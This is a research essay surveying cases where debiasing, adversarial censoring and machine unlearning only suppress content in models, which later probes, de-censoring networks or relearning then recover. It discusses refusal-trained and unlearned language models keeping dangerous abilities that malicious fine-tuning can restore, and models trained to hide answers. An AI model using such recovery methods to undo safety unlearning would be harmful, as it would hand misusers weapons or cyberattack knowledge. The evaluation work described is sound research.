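# Suppression mistaken for removal: one finding made repeatedly in fairness, privacy and AI safety research

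## Suppression and removal in a trained model

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. In 2016, researchers published a way to edit a vocabulary's embeddings that reduced their measured gender bias to zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, trained a classifier on the edited embeddings, and it still separated most of the words stereotyped as male from those stereotyped as female.

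Machine learning researchers have found much the same thing with other methods and other content. A method appears to remove something from a model, but a later test recovers much of it. This has happened with race and gender in the internals of classifiers, personal data and copyrighted text in language models, knowledge useful for making weapons, and abilities that a chat model declines to use.

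### How content gets into a model

Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks, programs that pass numbers through successive layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network is shown examples and its weights are adjusted when it makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Developers don't write a fact or a prejudice into a particular weight, so they can't look one up and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an engineer can find an entry and delete it. To be certain that a document has no influence on a model, the developer generally has to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive for large models.

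Word embeddings are a simple case of learned content. The training program processes a large body of text and assigns each word a list of numbers (a vector) based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, describe the result as "a dictionary of sorts for computer programs". Differences between vectors capture relations between words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king" and, in the embedding they studied, roughly the same as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

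An embedding of this kind gives each word one fixed vector. A larger network uses the same weights for every input but computes new vectors, called representations, at every layer for each one. In a language model, the last layer turns the final representation into a score for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then turns the scores into probabilities.

Developers usually train such a model in two stages. Pre-training, which can take weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips, exposes it to billions or trillions of examples and gives it broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains it more briefly on narrower data to adapt it to a particular use. Many of the methods discussed here come after pre-training, so they work on weights that already encode what the model learned from the broad data.

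Researchers test what information a model's representations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the representations to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. The model's own weights do not change. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the representations contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, advises caution even then, because a probe can memorise its training examples, and probes decode a surprising amount from networks with random weights. One control, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train a second probe on scrambled labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and to count only the margin by which the real probe does better. A good score also doesn't establish that the model uses the property, since later layers may ignore the information. A bad score is harder to interpret. *Understanding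 AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two explanations for it, that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

### Suppression, removal and recovery tests

Suppression stops a model from showing some content but leaves that content recoverable from the model. Removal changes the model so that nobody can recover more of the content from it than from a model that never had it.

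The last clause of that definition is needed because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every document containing a telephone number and trains a new model from scratch. The new model may still produce the number, because it has learned from other documents what telephone numbers look like. It would be odd to call this a failure of removal, so removal is measured against a reference model trained without the content, not by whether the model can still produce it.

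A recovery test checks whether the content can be recovered after the method has been applied, and it plays no part in designing the method. If designers train a model until a certain probe fails, that failure is weak evidence that other probes will fail, because it is what they optimised for. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this type, which trains a language model against probes at several layers at once. The paper also tests the method against a different attack, a short round of further training on a little of the deleted material. On a benchmark of news articles, the model's score for recovered knowledge was 19 percent lower than that of an earlier method built to resist such training, but much of the deleted knowledge still came back.

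Recovery tests can also err in the other direction, by finding content that the method could not have removed. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied twelve methods for making an image classifier forget one class of pictures, which in one experiment was birds. They then copied bird-related features from the original classifier into the middle layers of the altered ones and measured whether bird recognition returned. It did with most methods. One of the twelve was to go back to the pre-trained network and fine-tune it on only the other nine classes, and even then accuracy on birds rose from zero to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that the network had kept its features for birds from pre-training, which is plausible. But the test also feeds in values from the original model, amplified tenfold, and these may account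 for part of the recovery. Either way, a high recovery score is hard to interpret without a score from the same test on a model that lacks the content itself, not just one trained without a particular batch of data that carried it.

Some methods aim only to suppress. *SoK* (2025), a systematisation of the research on language models, treats these "suppression-intended" methods as a separate, pragmatic class because irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Suppression becomes a problem when someone reports it as removal or a reader mistakes it for removal.

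### Why a method's own measure does not settle the matter

Anyone who proposes such a method also proposes a measure for judging it. The measure for the edited word embeddings was each word's position along a line from "she" to "he", which the edit itself set to zero. The score was therefore certain to be perfect, regardless of what information remained in the rest of the vector.

The same difficulty arises in language models, though less obviously. The usual method there is machine unlearning, which alters a trained model, without fully retraining it, so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Its users divide the data into a forget set, whose effect they want to undo, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as before. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, examined how researchers score the results and found that they most often count unlearning as successful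 when the model fails to reproduce the right answers to questions about the forget set. A model can fail because it no longer has the answers, because it has learned to say "I don't know", or because the method has scrambled its responses to such questions. Each of these lowers the model's score on the questions, and a blanket refusal may lower it most. A model retrained without the forget set would still get some answers partly right by inference, so the lowest-scoring model may be quite unlike the one that unlearning was meant to imitate. Yoon and colleagues add that accepting output failure as the score creates a selection pressure in favour of methods that block outputs.

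Reisizadeh and colleagues give a mathematical reason why outputs cannot show whether content has been removed or only suppressed. Write *r* for the final representation. The last layer computes a list of scores *Wr + b*, one for each token, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Suppose the unwanted content shows up in *r* as movement along some direction *v*, and suppose that *Wv* is a list of equal numbers. Moving *r* along *v* then changes every score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. No prompt will bring the content out through that layer, but anyone who can read *r* along *v* can recover all of it. Altering *W* is enough to turn an ordinary model into this one, so the layers that produce the content can stay as they were.

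The argument shows only that a model could suppress information without removing it. To test whether this happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of several unlearned models to generate whole answers. One question, from the news benchmark, asked in what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After a widely used unlearning method, the model incorrectly answered 2004, but the probe at a layer shortly before the last gave the correct year, 2005. One correct answer could be luck, but they trained the probes on one part of the forget set and scored them on questions from another, and they report substantial recovery on three benchmarks and across a range of methods.

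### Recoverable by whom

Whether content is recoverable depends on what the person trying to recover it may do. Three levels of access matter.

With access to *outputs only*, a tester can rephrase or translate prompts, or try the adversarial prompts known as jailbreaks, and read the replies, but cannot see the computation. With access to *internal representations*, the tester can also train probes on them, or alter them while the model runs, as Jang and colleagues did; the weights stay fixed. With access to the *weights with further training*, the tester can change the model itself. The characteristic test at this level is relearning, in which the tester briefly trains the model after unlearning to see how readily the content returns. If the content returns much faster than a model without it could learn it, the unlearning method had left most of it in place.

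Evaluators of commercial systems use different terms for these levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which correspond roughly to the three levels, and includes fine-tuning under white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning separately, as "outside-the-box". Whichever label is used, a tester needs permission to train the model, and not only to inspect its weights, to run a relearning test.

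Two claims about removal can both be correct yet seem to contradict each other if they don't state what level of access to the model they assume. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) classes unlearning as erasure, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back while the weights stay fixed. Dingeto grants that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. In models he had trained to hide answers, a linear readout of the model's representations picked out the correct option in a multiple-choice question about 85 percent of the time. After unlearning, its accuracy fell to the level for questions that the model had never been able to answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) requires an unlearned model to be equivalent to a retrained one, even against somebody with full access to the weights, and concludes that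 none of the surveyed methods meets this standard.

The disagreement between Dingeto and Reisizadeh is narrower, since both looked at representations. Reisizadeh and colleagues report severe leakage in cases where linear probes had indicated successful forgetting. The results differ because a decoder trained to write out answers is a stronger test than a linear probe, which only looks for a direction in the representation space. So even for a claim about one level of access, researchers have to state how strong a test they used.

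### Three research communities

Three research communities with different aims tried to remove content from models, and those aims imply different levels of access.

Fairness researchers want decisions that do not depend on protected attributes such as race or gender. They use "debiasing" to mean altering a model or its embeddings to reduce a measured social bias. Censoring means training a model so that its representations do not reveal a chosen attribute. Bias can cause harm even without an attacker. Gonen and Goldberg describe a program that sorts job applications and learns to favour men from words with a male association, without needing to use "he" or "she". Such a program takes embeddings as its input, so the fairness problem begins in the representations.

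Privacy researchers want to ensure that nobody can recover a person's data from a model. Much of their work responds to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as stored records, though Bogen and colleagues note that this is still in dispute. Scrapping a whole model over one request would be extreme, and retraining for each request is expensive, so researchers have turned to unlearning. Copyright holders have since made similar demands, but they often object to the reproduction of their text, and Shankar and colleagues accept suppression as a sufficient defence against that under ordinary conditions. Suppression may not satisfy a legal duty to delete the data.

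AI safety researchers want to keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, from people who would misuse them. Besides unlearning, they rely on refusal training, which is fine-tuning that makes a model decline certain requests. If a model stays on its developer's servers, controlling its outputs may prevent much of the misuse. But developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that these models are only several months behind the best proprietary systems, and that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what it can do after malicious fine-tuning. This is the most demanding of the three levels, and a model that only refuses to use a dangerous ability it still has is unlikely to meet it.

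Six cases from these communities, beginning with word embeddings, each pair a reported success with a later negative result, a finding that a method does not do what its developers reported or expected. For each case, the questions are how much of the content came back, at which level of access, compared with which reference model, and whether the developers had claimed removal at all. If the answers agree across embeddings, classifiers and chat models, there is a case for calling this one finding made six times. If they do not, the cases may have only the word "hidden" in common.

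## Gender bias in word embeddings

Word embeddings are the simplest of the six cases. The vectors are the whole product, so anyone who downloads them has everything needed to test whether the gender bias can be recovered.

### Setting the gender direction to zero

The first method comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with 300-number word vectors that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles, and scaled each vector to length one. The dot product of two scaled vectors (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) then measures how similar the words are, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

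The bias of a word *w* is its projection on the line from "she" to "he", *w* · (*he* − *she*), which is positive toward "he" and negative toward "she". Any single pair is noisy. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. The team therefore took ten pairs, such as "mother" and "father", and computed the direction *g* that best accounts for all ten differences. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute projection on *g* was 0.08. Projections on the line between "she" and "he" correlated moderately with American crowd-workers' judgments of which occupations carry a stereotype (a rank correlation of 0.51).

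The edit leaves alone words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister" and "queen". Dictionary definitions supplied 218 of these, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 in the full vocabulary of three million. From every other word the edit subtracts the part that lies along *g*, and then rescales the result to length one:

*w′* = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*‖

The projection of *w′* on *g* is zero for every neutral word. A further step, called equalising, makes paired words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except along *g*, where they get equal and opposite values. Any neutral word, such as "babysit", is then equally far from both words in any equalised pair.

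To test whether this made a difference people would notice, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd-workers to judge each. The share that a majority judged stereotypical fell from 19 to 6 percent. To complete the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to ...", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the edited one "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the new embeddings "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias", a claim about effects in use that goes well beyond the geometry.

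Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, intervened during training instead. They objected that the earlier method relies on a classifier to pick out the neutral words, so the classifier's mistakes carry over, and that it destroys gender information that medicine and social science need. They modified GloVe, a program that fits the dot products of word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. They reserved the last coordinate of every vector for gender, so that anyone who wants neutral vectors can drop it, and added two terms to the quantity that training minimises. One separates words that are male by definition from words that are female by definition on the last coordinate. The other penalises each neutral word by (*v* · *a*)², where *a* is the rest of its vector and *v* is the average difference between male and female words in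 those remaining coordinates.

The newer method reduced the average projection of occupation words from 0.080 in standard GloVe to 0.052. The 2016 edit, applied to the same GloVe vectors, reduced it to 0.019. The newer method was weaker by this measure, but it was much better at keeping "waiter" and "waitress" apart while reducing the association between "doctor" and "nurse".

### Bias outside the gender direction

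Both methods act on a word's position along one line. Suppose an embedding had just two coordinates, the first of them the position between "she" (negative) and "he" (positive), and contained these four words:

| Word | Original vector | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| captain | (0.5, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| mechanic | (0.4, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |

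Measured bias is now zero for all four words, but the sign of the second coordinate still separates them into two groups. "Nurse" is 0.1 from "receptionist" and 1.6 from "captain", compared with 0.14 and 1.89 before the edit. The second coordinate could reflect how often a word appears near discussion of caring for people, which would be enough to separate the words even if the coordinate doesn't represent gender itself.

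A real embedding has hundreds of other coordinates, and the edit changes them very little. The similarity of two words is the product of their projections on *g* plus the contribution from the other directions. For two occupations with the average projection of 0.08, the product is 0.0064, so deleting *g* hardly changes their similarity. Gonen and Goldberg make the general point that nearly all pairs of words keep their earlier similarity, so words that shared a bias stay close together.

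They tested this on the embeddings that both teams had released. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and measured each remaining word's original bias in the unedited embeddings. First, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. Then they took the 5,000 most biased words and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict the original gender bias of the other 4,000. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased, and correlated that count with the word's original bias.

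| Recovery test | Original word2vec | After the 2016 edit | Standard GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score about 50 percent on the first two rows. The clustering result is perhaps more striking, because the algorithm is given no gender labels and will find the split only if it is one of the most prominent features of the vectors. Clustering recovers more gender information after the 2016 edit, while the classifier recovers more from the gender-neutral GloVe, so neither score is a reliable measure of how much remains. In a separate test of both edited embeddings, male and female first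 names kept statistically significant associations with career and family words, and with mathematics, science and arts words.

It is less clear how much of the remaining gender information is bias. Gonen and Goldberg compared each edited embedding with its unedited version, but not with an embedding trained on text free of gender stereotypes. The most biased words include "bra", "breastfeeding", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and even a stereotype-free embedding would presumably put some distance between those subjects. Fifty percent is therefore probably too low a baseline for an unbiased embedding. The small drop from the "before" columns to the "after" columns does not depend on that baseline, and it shows that the edits left most of the recoverable information in place.

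Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen part of the problem. The longer version of their paper defines "indirect bias" as an association between two neutral words that arises from gender, such as the closeness of "receptionist" to "softball". Their formula for the share of a similarity due to gender recomputes the similarity without *g* and expresses the change as a fraction of the original. For "receptionist" and "softball" the share was 67 percent. After the edit, "receptionist" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end of a line between "softball" and "football", while "bookkeeper" slipped only from second place to fourth. They wrote that they had no ground truth for quantifying the improvement, yet in the discussion section they said the method significantly reduced indirect bias too. Gonen and Goldberg complain in a footnote that the longer paper treats indirect bias mostly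 as a nuance and does not quantify its extent before and after debiasing. The formula could not have measured what remained after debiasing, because it measures only the contribution of *g*, which the edit has already set to zero. It would have returned zero for every pair of neutral words.

### Repeated projection and LEACE

If deleting one direction is not enough, the obvious remedy is to delete more and use the data to choose them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), including Gonen and Goldberg, trained a linear classifier to predict a word's gender bias and deleted from every vector the component that the classifier relied on. They then trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this for 35 rounds in total. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds the results, so it can only draw a flat boundary between groups. After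 ten rounds, linear classifiers could sort words by gender with 54.4 percent accuracy. Deleting ten directions that people had chosen, such as "girl" minus "boy", left accuracy at 80.7 percent, which suggests that an embedding encodes gender in ways that people would not think to list.

After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, and the two clusters had disappeared. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also dropped to chance. However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. The embeddings would have appeared free of gender information if the team had run only the 2019 classifier and clustering tests. Ravfogel and colleagues call their aim "linear guarding" and list nonlinear classifiers among the method's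 limitations, and they did not claim to have removed all gender information.

They also point out that a word's neighbours are an ambiguous test of bias. If words for scientific professions began with a male bias, "chemist" will still count as male-biased by its neighbours even if all it shares with them is science.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection provides linear guarding comparable to that of thirty-five rounds of projection and disturbs the rest of the embedding less. Repeated projection did better on a test of word associations, but most of its effects appeared after the linear information was already gone. The paper cites this as a reason to doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

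*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves why one projection can suffice. It shows that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every group. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so if the averages are the same, the predictor gives every group the same output on average. Under a convex loss, the kind of penalty developers normally use to train classifiers, outputs that vary around a value never do better on average than that value itself, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. The paper also shows that if the averages differ, some linear predictor beats the constant guess under cross-entropy, the most common such loss.

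LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, finds the directions that correlate with the concept, deletes them and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. That is no more than the 2016 edit removed, but LEACE computes the direction from the words that need protecting instead of from "he" and "she".

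In the invented four-word example, the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" is (−0.45, 0.85), and the average of "captain" and "mechanic" is (0.45, −0.85). LEACE moves "nurse" and "mechanic" to the same point, (−0.05, −0.05), and "receptionist" and "captain" to (0.05, 0.05). Each point then holds one word from each group, so no classifier of any kind can tell the groups apart.

That example is unusually tidy. Suppose instead that three female-stereotyped words lie at 0, 0 and 3 on a line, and three male-stereotyped words all lie at 1. Both groups average 1, so the theorem applies and LEACE has nothing to remove. But a rule that checks whether a word lies close to 1 sorts all six correctly. Position on the line alone is also slightly informative, since the male word is higher in six of the nine possible pairings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise notes that equal averages rule out a lower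 convex loss, but that a linear score can still be useful for ranking people.

The guarantee also holds only for the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender might be hidden in a set of biographies overall but still detectable among the nurses alone, so they trained each round's classifier on biographies from a single randomly chosen profession.

Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on such biographies, using vectors from BERT, an early language model. A linear classifier's predictions of gender fell to chance, while the accuracy of a second classifier, which predicted each person's profession, fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. For each profession, the team also compared how often the second classifier correctly recognised the women and the men who held it. The root-mean-square gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit. But when the team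 refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose back to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. The refitted classifier was also linear, so the theorem still applied. Giving women and men the same average vector overall evidently doesn't prevent a classifier from treating them differently within a profession.

### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, a representation could carry the concept in what amounts to encrypted form. Work from 2025 and 2026 has still had some success. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) returns to gender in GloVe embeddings and reports that it is almost fully erased, even with neutral words as a third category. The method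 projects the vectors into a smaller space. Gender becomes steadily harder to recover as that space shrinks, but whatever else the discarded dimensions held is lost too.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) describe earlier methods as still vulnerable to nonlinear attack. Their method erases a concept gradually, so they can plot how much usefulness is lost with each increase in protection. They found that less is lost with representations from more capable models, which keep different attributes better separated.

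Later papers still treat removal as an open problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that existing nonlinear methods give only limited guarantees of complete erasure, and offers its own proof for representations that are independent of the concept but still allow the input to be reconstructed. It adds that adversarial training, the approach behind much of the censoring work on race and gender, does not by itself guarantee removal. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) chooses its settings with a linear test, then reports results from a nonlinear probe and from separate probes within each task class. It presents these results as improvements at a matched level of linear leakage, not as guarantees that the concept is gone, which makes its claims narrower than those of 2016 and much easier to check.

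### Whether bias in an embedding predicts harm

All the recovery tests so far have been on word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg did not test any software that uses the vectors, so their concern about a program that sorts job applications is an argument about what such a program could learn.

In applications, the original methods reduced bias more than the phrase "lipstick on a pig" suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained a program for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They scored it on sentences in which "he" refers to a chief executive and "she" to a receptionist, and on the same sentences with the pronouns swapped. With standard GloVe, the program did 30.2 points better on the stereotypical set. Dropping the reserved gender coordinate cut the gap to 16.1 points, and the 2016 edit cut it to 15.7. Both methods roughly halved the bias in this task, although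 later tests showed that most of the gender information was still in the embeddings. This is probably because the task depends on direct links between pronouns and occupations, which the edits break. A program that learns from past hiring decisions could rely on similarities between neutral words, which the edits hardly change.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) challenged a broader assumption of research on debiasing embeddings, that less bias in the vectors means less bias in the programs that use them. The researchers could find no study that had confirmed this. They measured bias in the vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two sets of words (career and family words, for instance) lie to male and to female words. They used two methods to make embeddings more or less biased,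 then trained coreference programs and hate-speech detectors on them in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of models, they looked for a correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the trained programs. The clearest correlation was moderate, for English coreference with word2vec, and it disappeared with fastText, an embedding program that also uses parts of words. Under most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.

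Neither of the two was a projection method. In a footnote, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say that, given the 2019 result, they would expect projection to change the association score without changing bias in applications. Zhao and colleagues' coreference results are evidence against that expectation, at least for one task.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, considered the comparison unfair for another reason. One of the word sets tests whether mathematics is closer to male words than the arts are, while the coreference sentences concern professions, and there is no reason why one should predict the other. When the two researchers drew their word sets from the application's own test data, correlations became moderate to high for some measures of application bias but remained weak or absent for others.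 *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that such agreement can also depend on the dataset. An internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application lost almost all of that correlation (an *r*² of 0.025) when the researchers computed it on a different dataset from the one used for the application.

A bias score measured inside the embedding, good or bad, is therefore poor evidence of how fair the embedding will be in use. Gonen and Goldberg's result refutes the claim that the edits made the vectors gender-neutral, but does not show how much harm the remaining bias does. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to measure bias in the application. That view had become common by 2026. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), reviewing the literature on language models, describes bias as a family of context-dependent measurements, any one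 of which can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

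## Race, gender and identity in learned representations

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, showed that leaving race out of the data is not enough to make a program ignore it when other information can stand in for it. A longer version, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, gives the example of a lender in New York whose records have no column for race. The lender gives a bad credit rating to 95 percent of applicants from one neighbourhood, compared with 25 percent across the city. Census data show that 80 percent of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Even if everyone without a bad rating were black, 75 of every 80 black applicants there, or 94 percent, would still have received one.

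An analyst who suspects that a neighbourhood column reveals people's race can delete it. In text and photographs, the clues to a person's race or gender are spread over many words or pixels, so adversarial censoring instead tries to remove them from the representation that a network computes.

### Training against an adversary

The method uses three networks. An encoder *h* turns an input *x* into a representation *h*(*x*), a classifier *c* uses the representation to predict the task label *y*, and an adversary *adv* uses it to predict the protected attribute *z*. Write *L* for the loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Training pursues two objectives together:

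- Adversary: minimise *L*(*adv*(*h*(*x*)), *z*)
- Encoder and classifier: minimise *L*(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − *L*(*adv*(*h*(*x*)), *z*)

The minus sign means the encoder's score improves when the adversary's predictions get worse. If the adversary does no better than guessing, the developer hopes the representation no longer carries the attribute, in which case no decision based on the representation could depend on the attribute.

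Developers often combine the two objectives through gradient reversal. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the loss. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes representations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by −λ. Training therefore updates the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make those predictions worse. A larger λ gives censoring more influence over the encoder.

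### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or an unhappy emoji, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age group. The race labels came from an earlier project that had inferred them from location and wording, so they actually distinguish African-American English from standard American English, a difference that is easy to detect in text. Elazar and Goldberg split each attribute evenly within each task label, so guessing an attribute would be right half the time and the task label gave no clue to it.

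During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent and stayed there. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its representations. For race in the emoji task, the adversary scored 49.0 percent after 50 rounds of training. The fresh classifier, with the same architecture and the same training and test tweets, scored 56.0 percent. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the censoring, a fresh classifier reached 59.7 percent.

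| Task and attribute | Recovery without censoring | Recovery after censoring | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The encoder might have overfitted, learning to censor only the tweets it had trained on. Elazar and Goldberg ruled this out by training and testing fresh classifiers on tweets from that training set, and the classifiers still scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent. Rare words seemed to account for some of the leak. Tweets that almost every fresh classifier got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers split evenly, perhaps because training had not updated the vectors of rare words often enough to censor them. But when the researchers swapped parts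 between a leaky encoder and a well-censored one, they found that most of the leak came from the network that reads the word vectors in sequence, and less from the vectors themselves.

Strengthening the adversary helped only in some cases. Larger adversaries reduced the leak for gender and age but not for race in the emoji task. Raising λ to 3 in that task increased recovery to 60.2 percent, and at 5 the encoder failed to learn the main task. Five adversaries with different starting weights brought recovery down to 54.8 percent, but with ten the encoder again failed to learn the main task. In a less balanced dataset, 80 percent of one emoji class came from one racial group and 80 percent of the other class from the other group. There, one adversary cut recovery from 73.5 to 60.6 percent, two cut it only to 70.8, and five cut it to 58.6. No setting worked well throughout, and a developer could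 not have identified the better settings from the adversary's score alone.

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned part of the result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the gender and age experiments, whose data came from only 436 Twitter users. On tweets by new authors from the same collection, fresh classifiers were still more accurate than chance after censoring, at 53.7 percent for gender and 53.5 percent for age. The team then tested the same classifiers on other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. In six of eight tests on the censored models, accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The exceptions were 50.7 percent for gender in another Twitter sample and 55.1 percent for age in blogs. Classifiers trained on the uncensored models transferred just as poorly. Barrett and colleagues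 concluded that the leak consisted of correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people.

This is a serious objection to treating 58 percent as a measure of gender bias, but weaker evidence that the representations lack gender information. The team trained a classifier on one collection and applied it to another, but didn't train a new one on blogs or reviews, where it might have found different clues. They also didn't retest race, which had leaked most strongly. They describe their findings as orthogonal to the 2018 paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove what it targets.

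### Race and identity in images

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, approached the problem as one of privacy and cited the tweet experiments as an example of censoring. They considered systems that split a model between a phone and a remote server. The phone computes a representation of a photograph and sends that instead of the photograph itself. Anyone who sees the representation might infer things the owner never meant to share.

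They tested adversarial censoring and an alternative based on mutual information, *I*(*a*, *b*), which measures how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. For a representation *z*, an input *x*, a task label *y* and a sensitive attribute *s*, the alternative maximises

*I*(*z*, *y*) − β*I*(*z*, *x*) − λ*I*(*z*, *s*)

The first term keeps information about the task, the second discards information about the input in general, and the third discards information about the attribute. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation.

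Song and Shmatikov also devised a stronger recovery test, called de-censoring. The tester trains an uncensored model on examples labelled with the attribute (Song and Shmatikov allowed half as many as in the original training set). A small network then learns to convert each censored representation into the uncensored model's representation of the same input, and a classifier predicts the attribute from the result. At test time, the network receives only the censored representation, so it cannot add information that the representation lacks. In this respect the test is cleaner than copying features from the original model, as Jang and colleagues did with birds.

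| Attribute (task) | Chance | Uncensored | Adversarial, then de-censored | Information-theoretic, then de-censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (gender of face) | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28%, 59.38% | 53.30%, 54.31% |
| Identity (gender of face) | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23%, 40.37% | 10.61%, 16.40% |
| Type of scene (indoors or outdoors) | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56%, 19.71% | 2.29%, 3.10% |
| Age (patient mortality index) | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00%, 32.55% | 26.60%, 27.05% |

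For race, adversarial censoring seemed to remove almost half of the recoverable signal above chance, but de-censoring restored most of the loss. For identity, in a set of photographs called FaceScrub, de-censoring reached 40.37 percent, higher than the 33.65 percent recovered from the uncensored model. Censoring had not added information about who was in the picture. The 33.65 percent came from the plain test, and the paper gives no score for the stronger one on uncensored representations. (It prints the gain from de-censoring as 12.24 points, though its own two scores differ by 10.14.)

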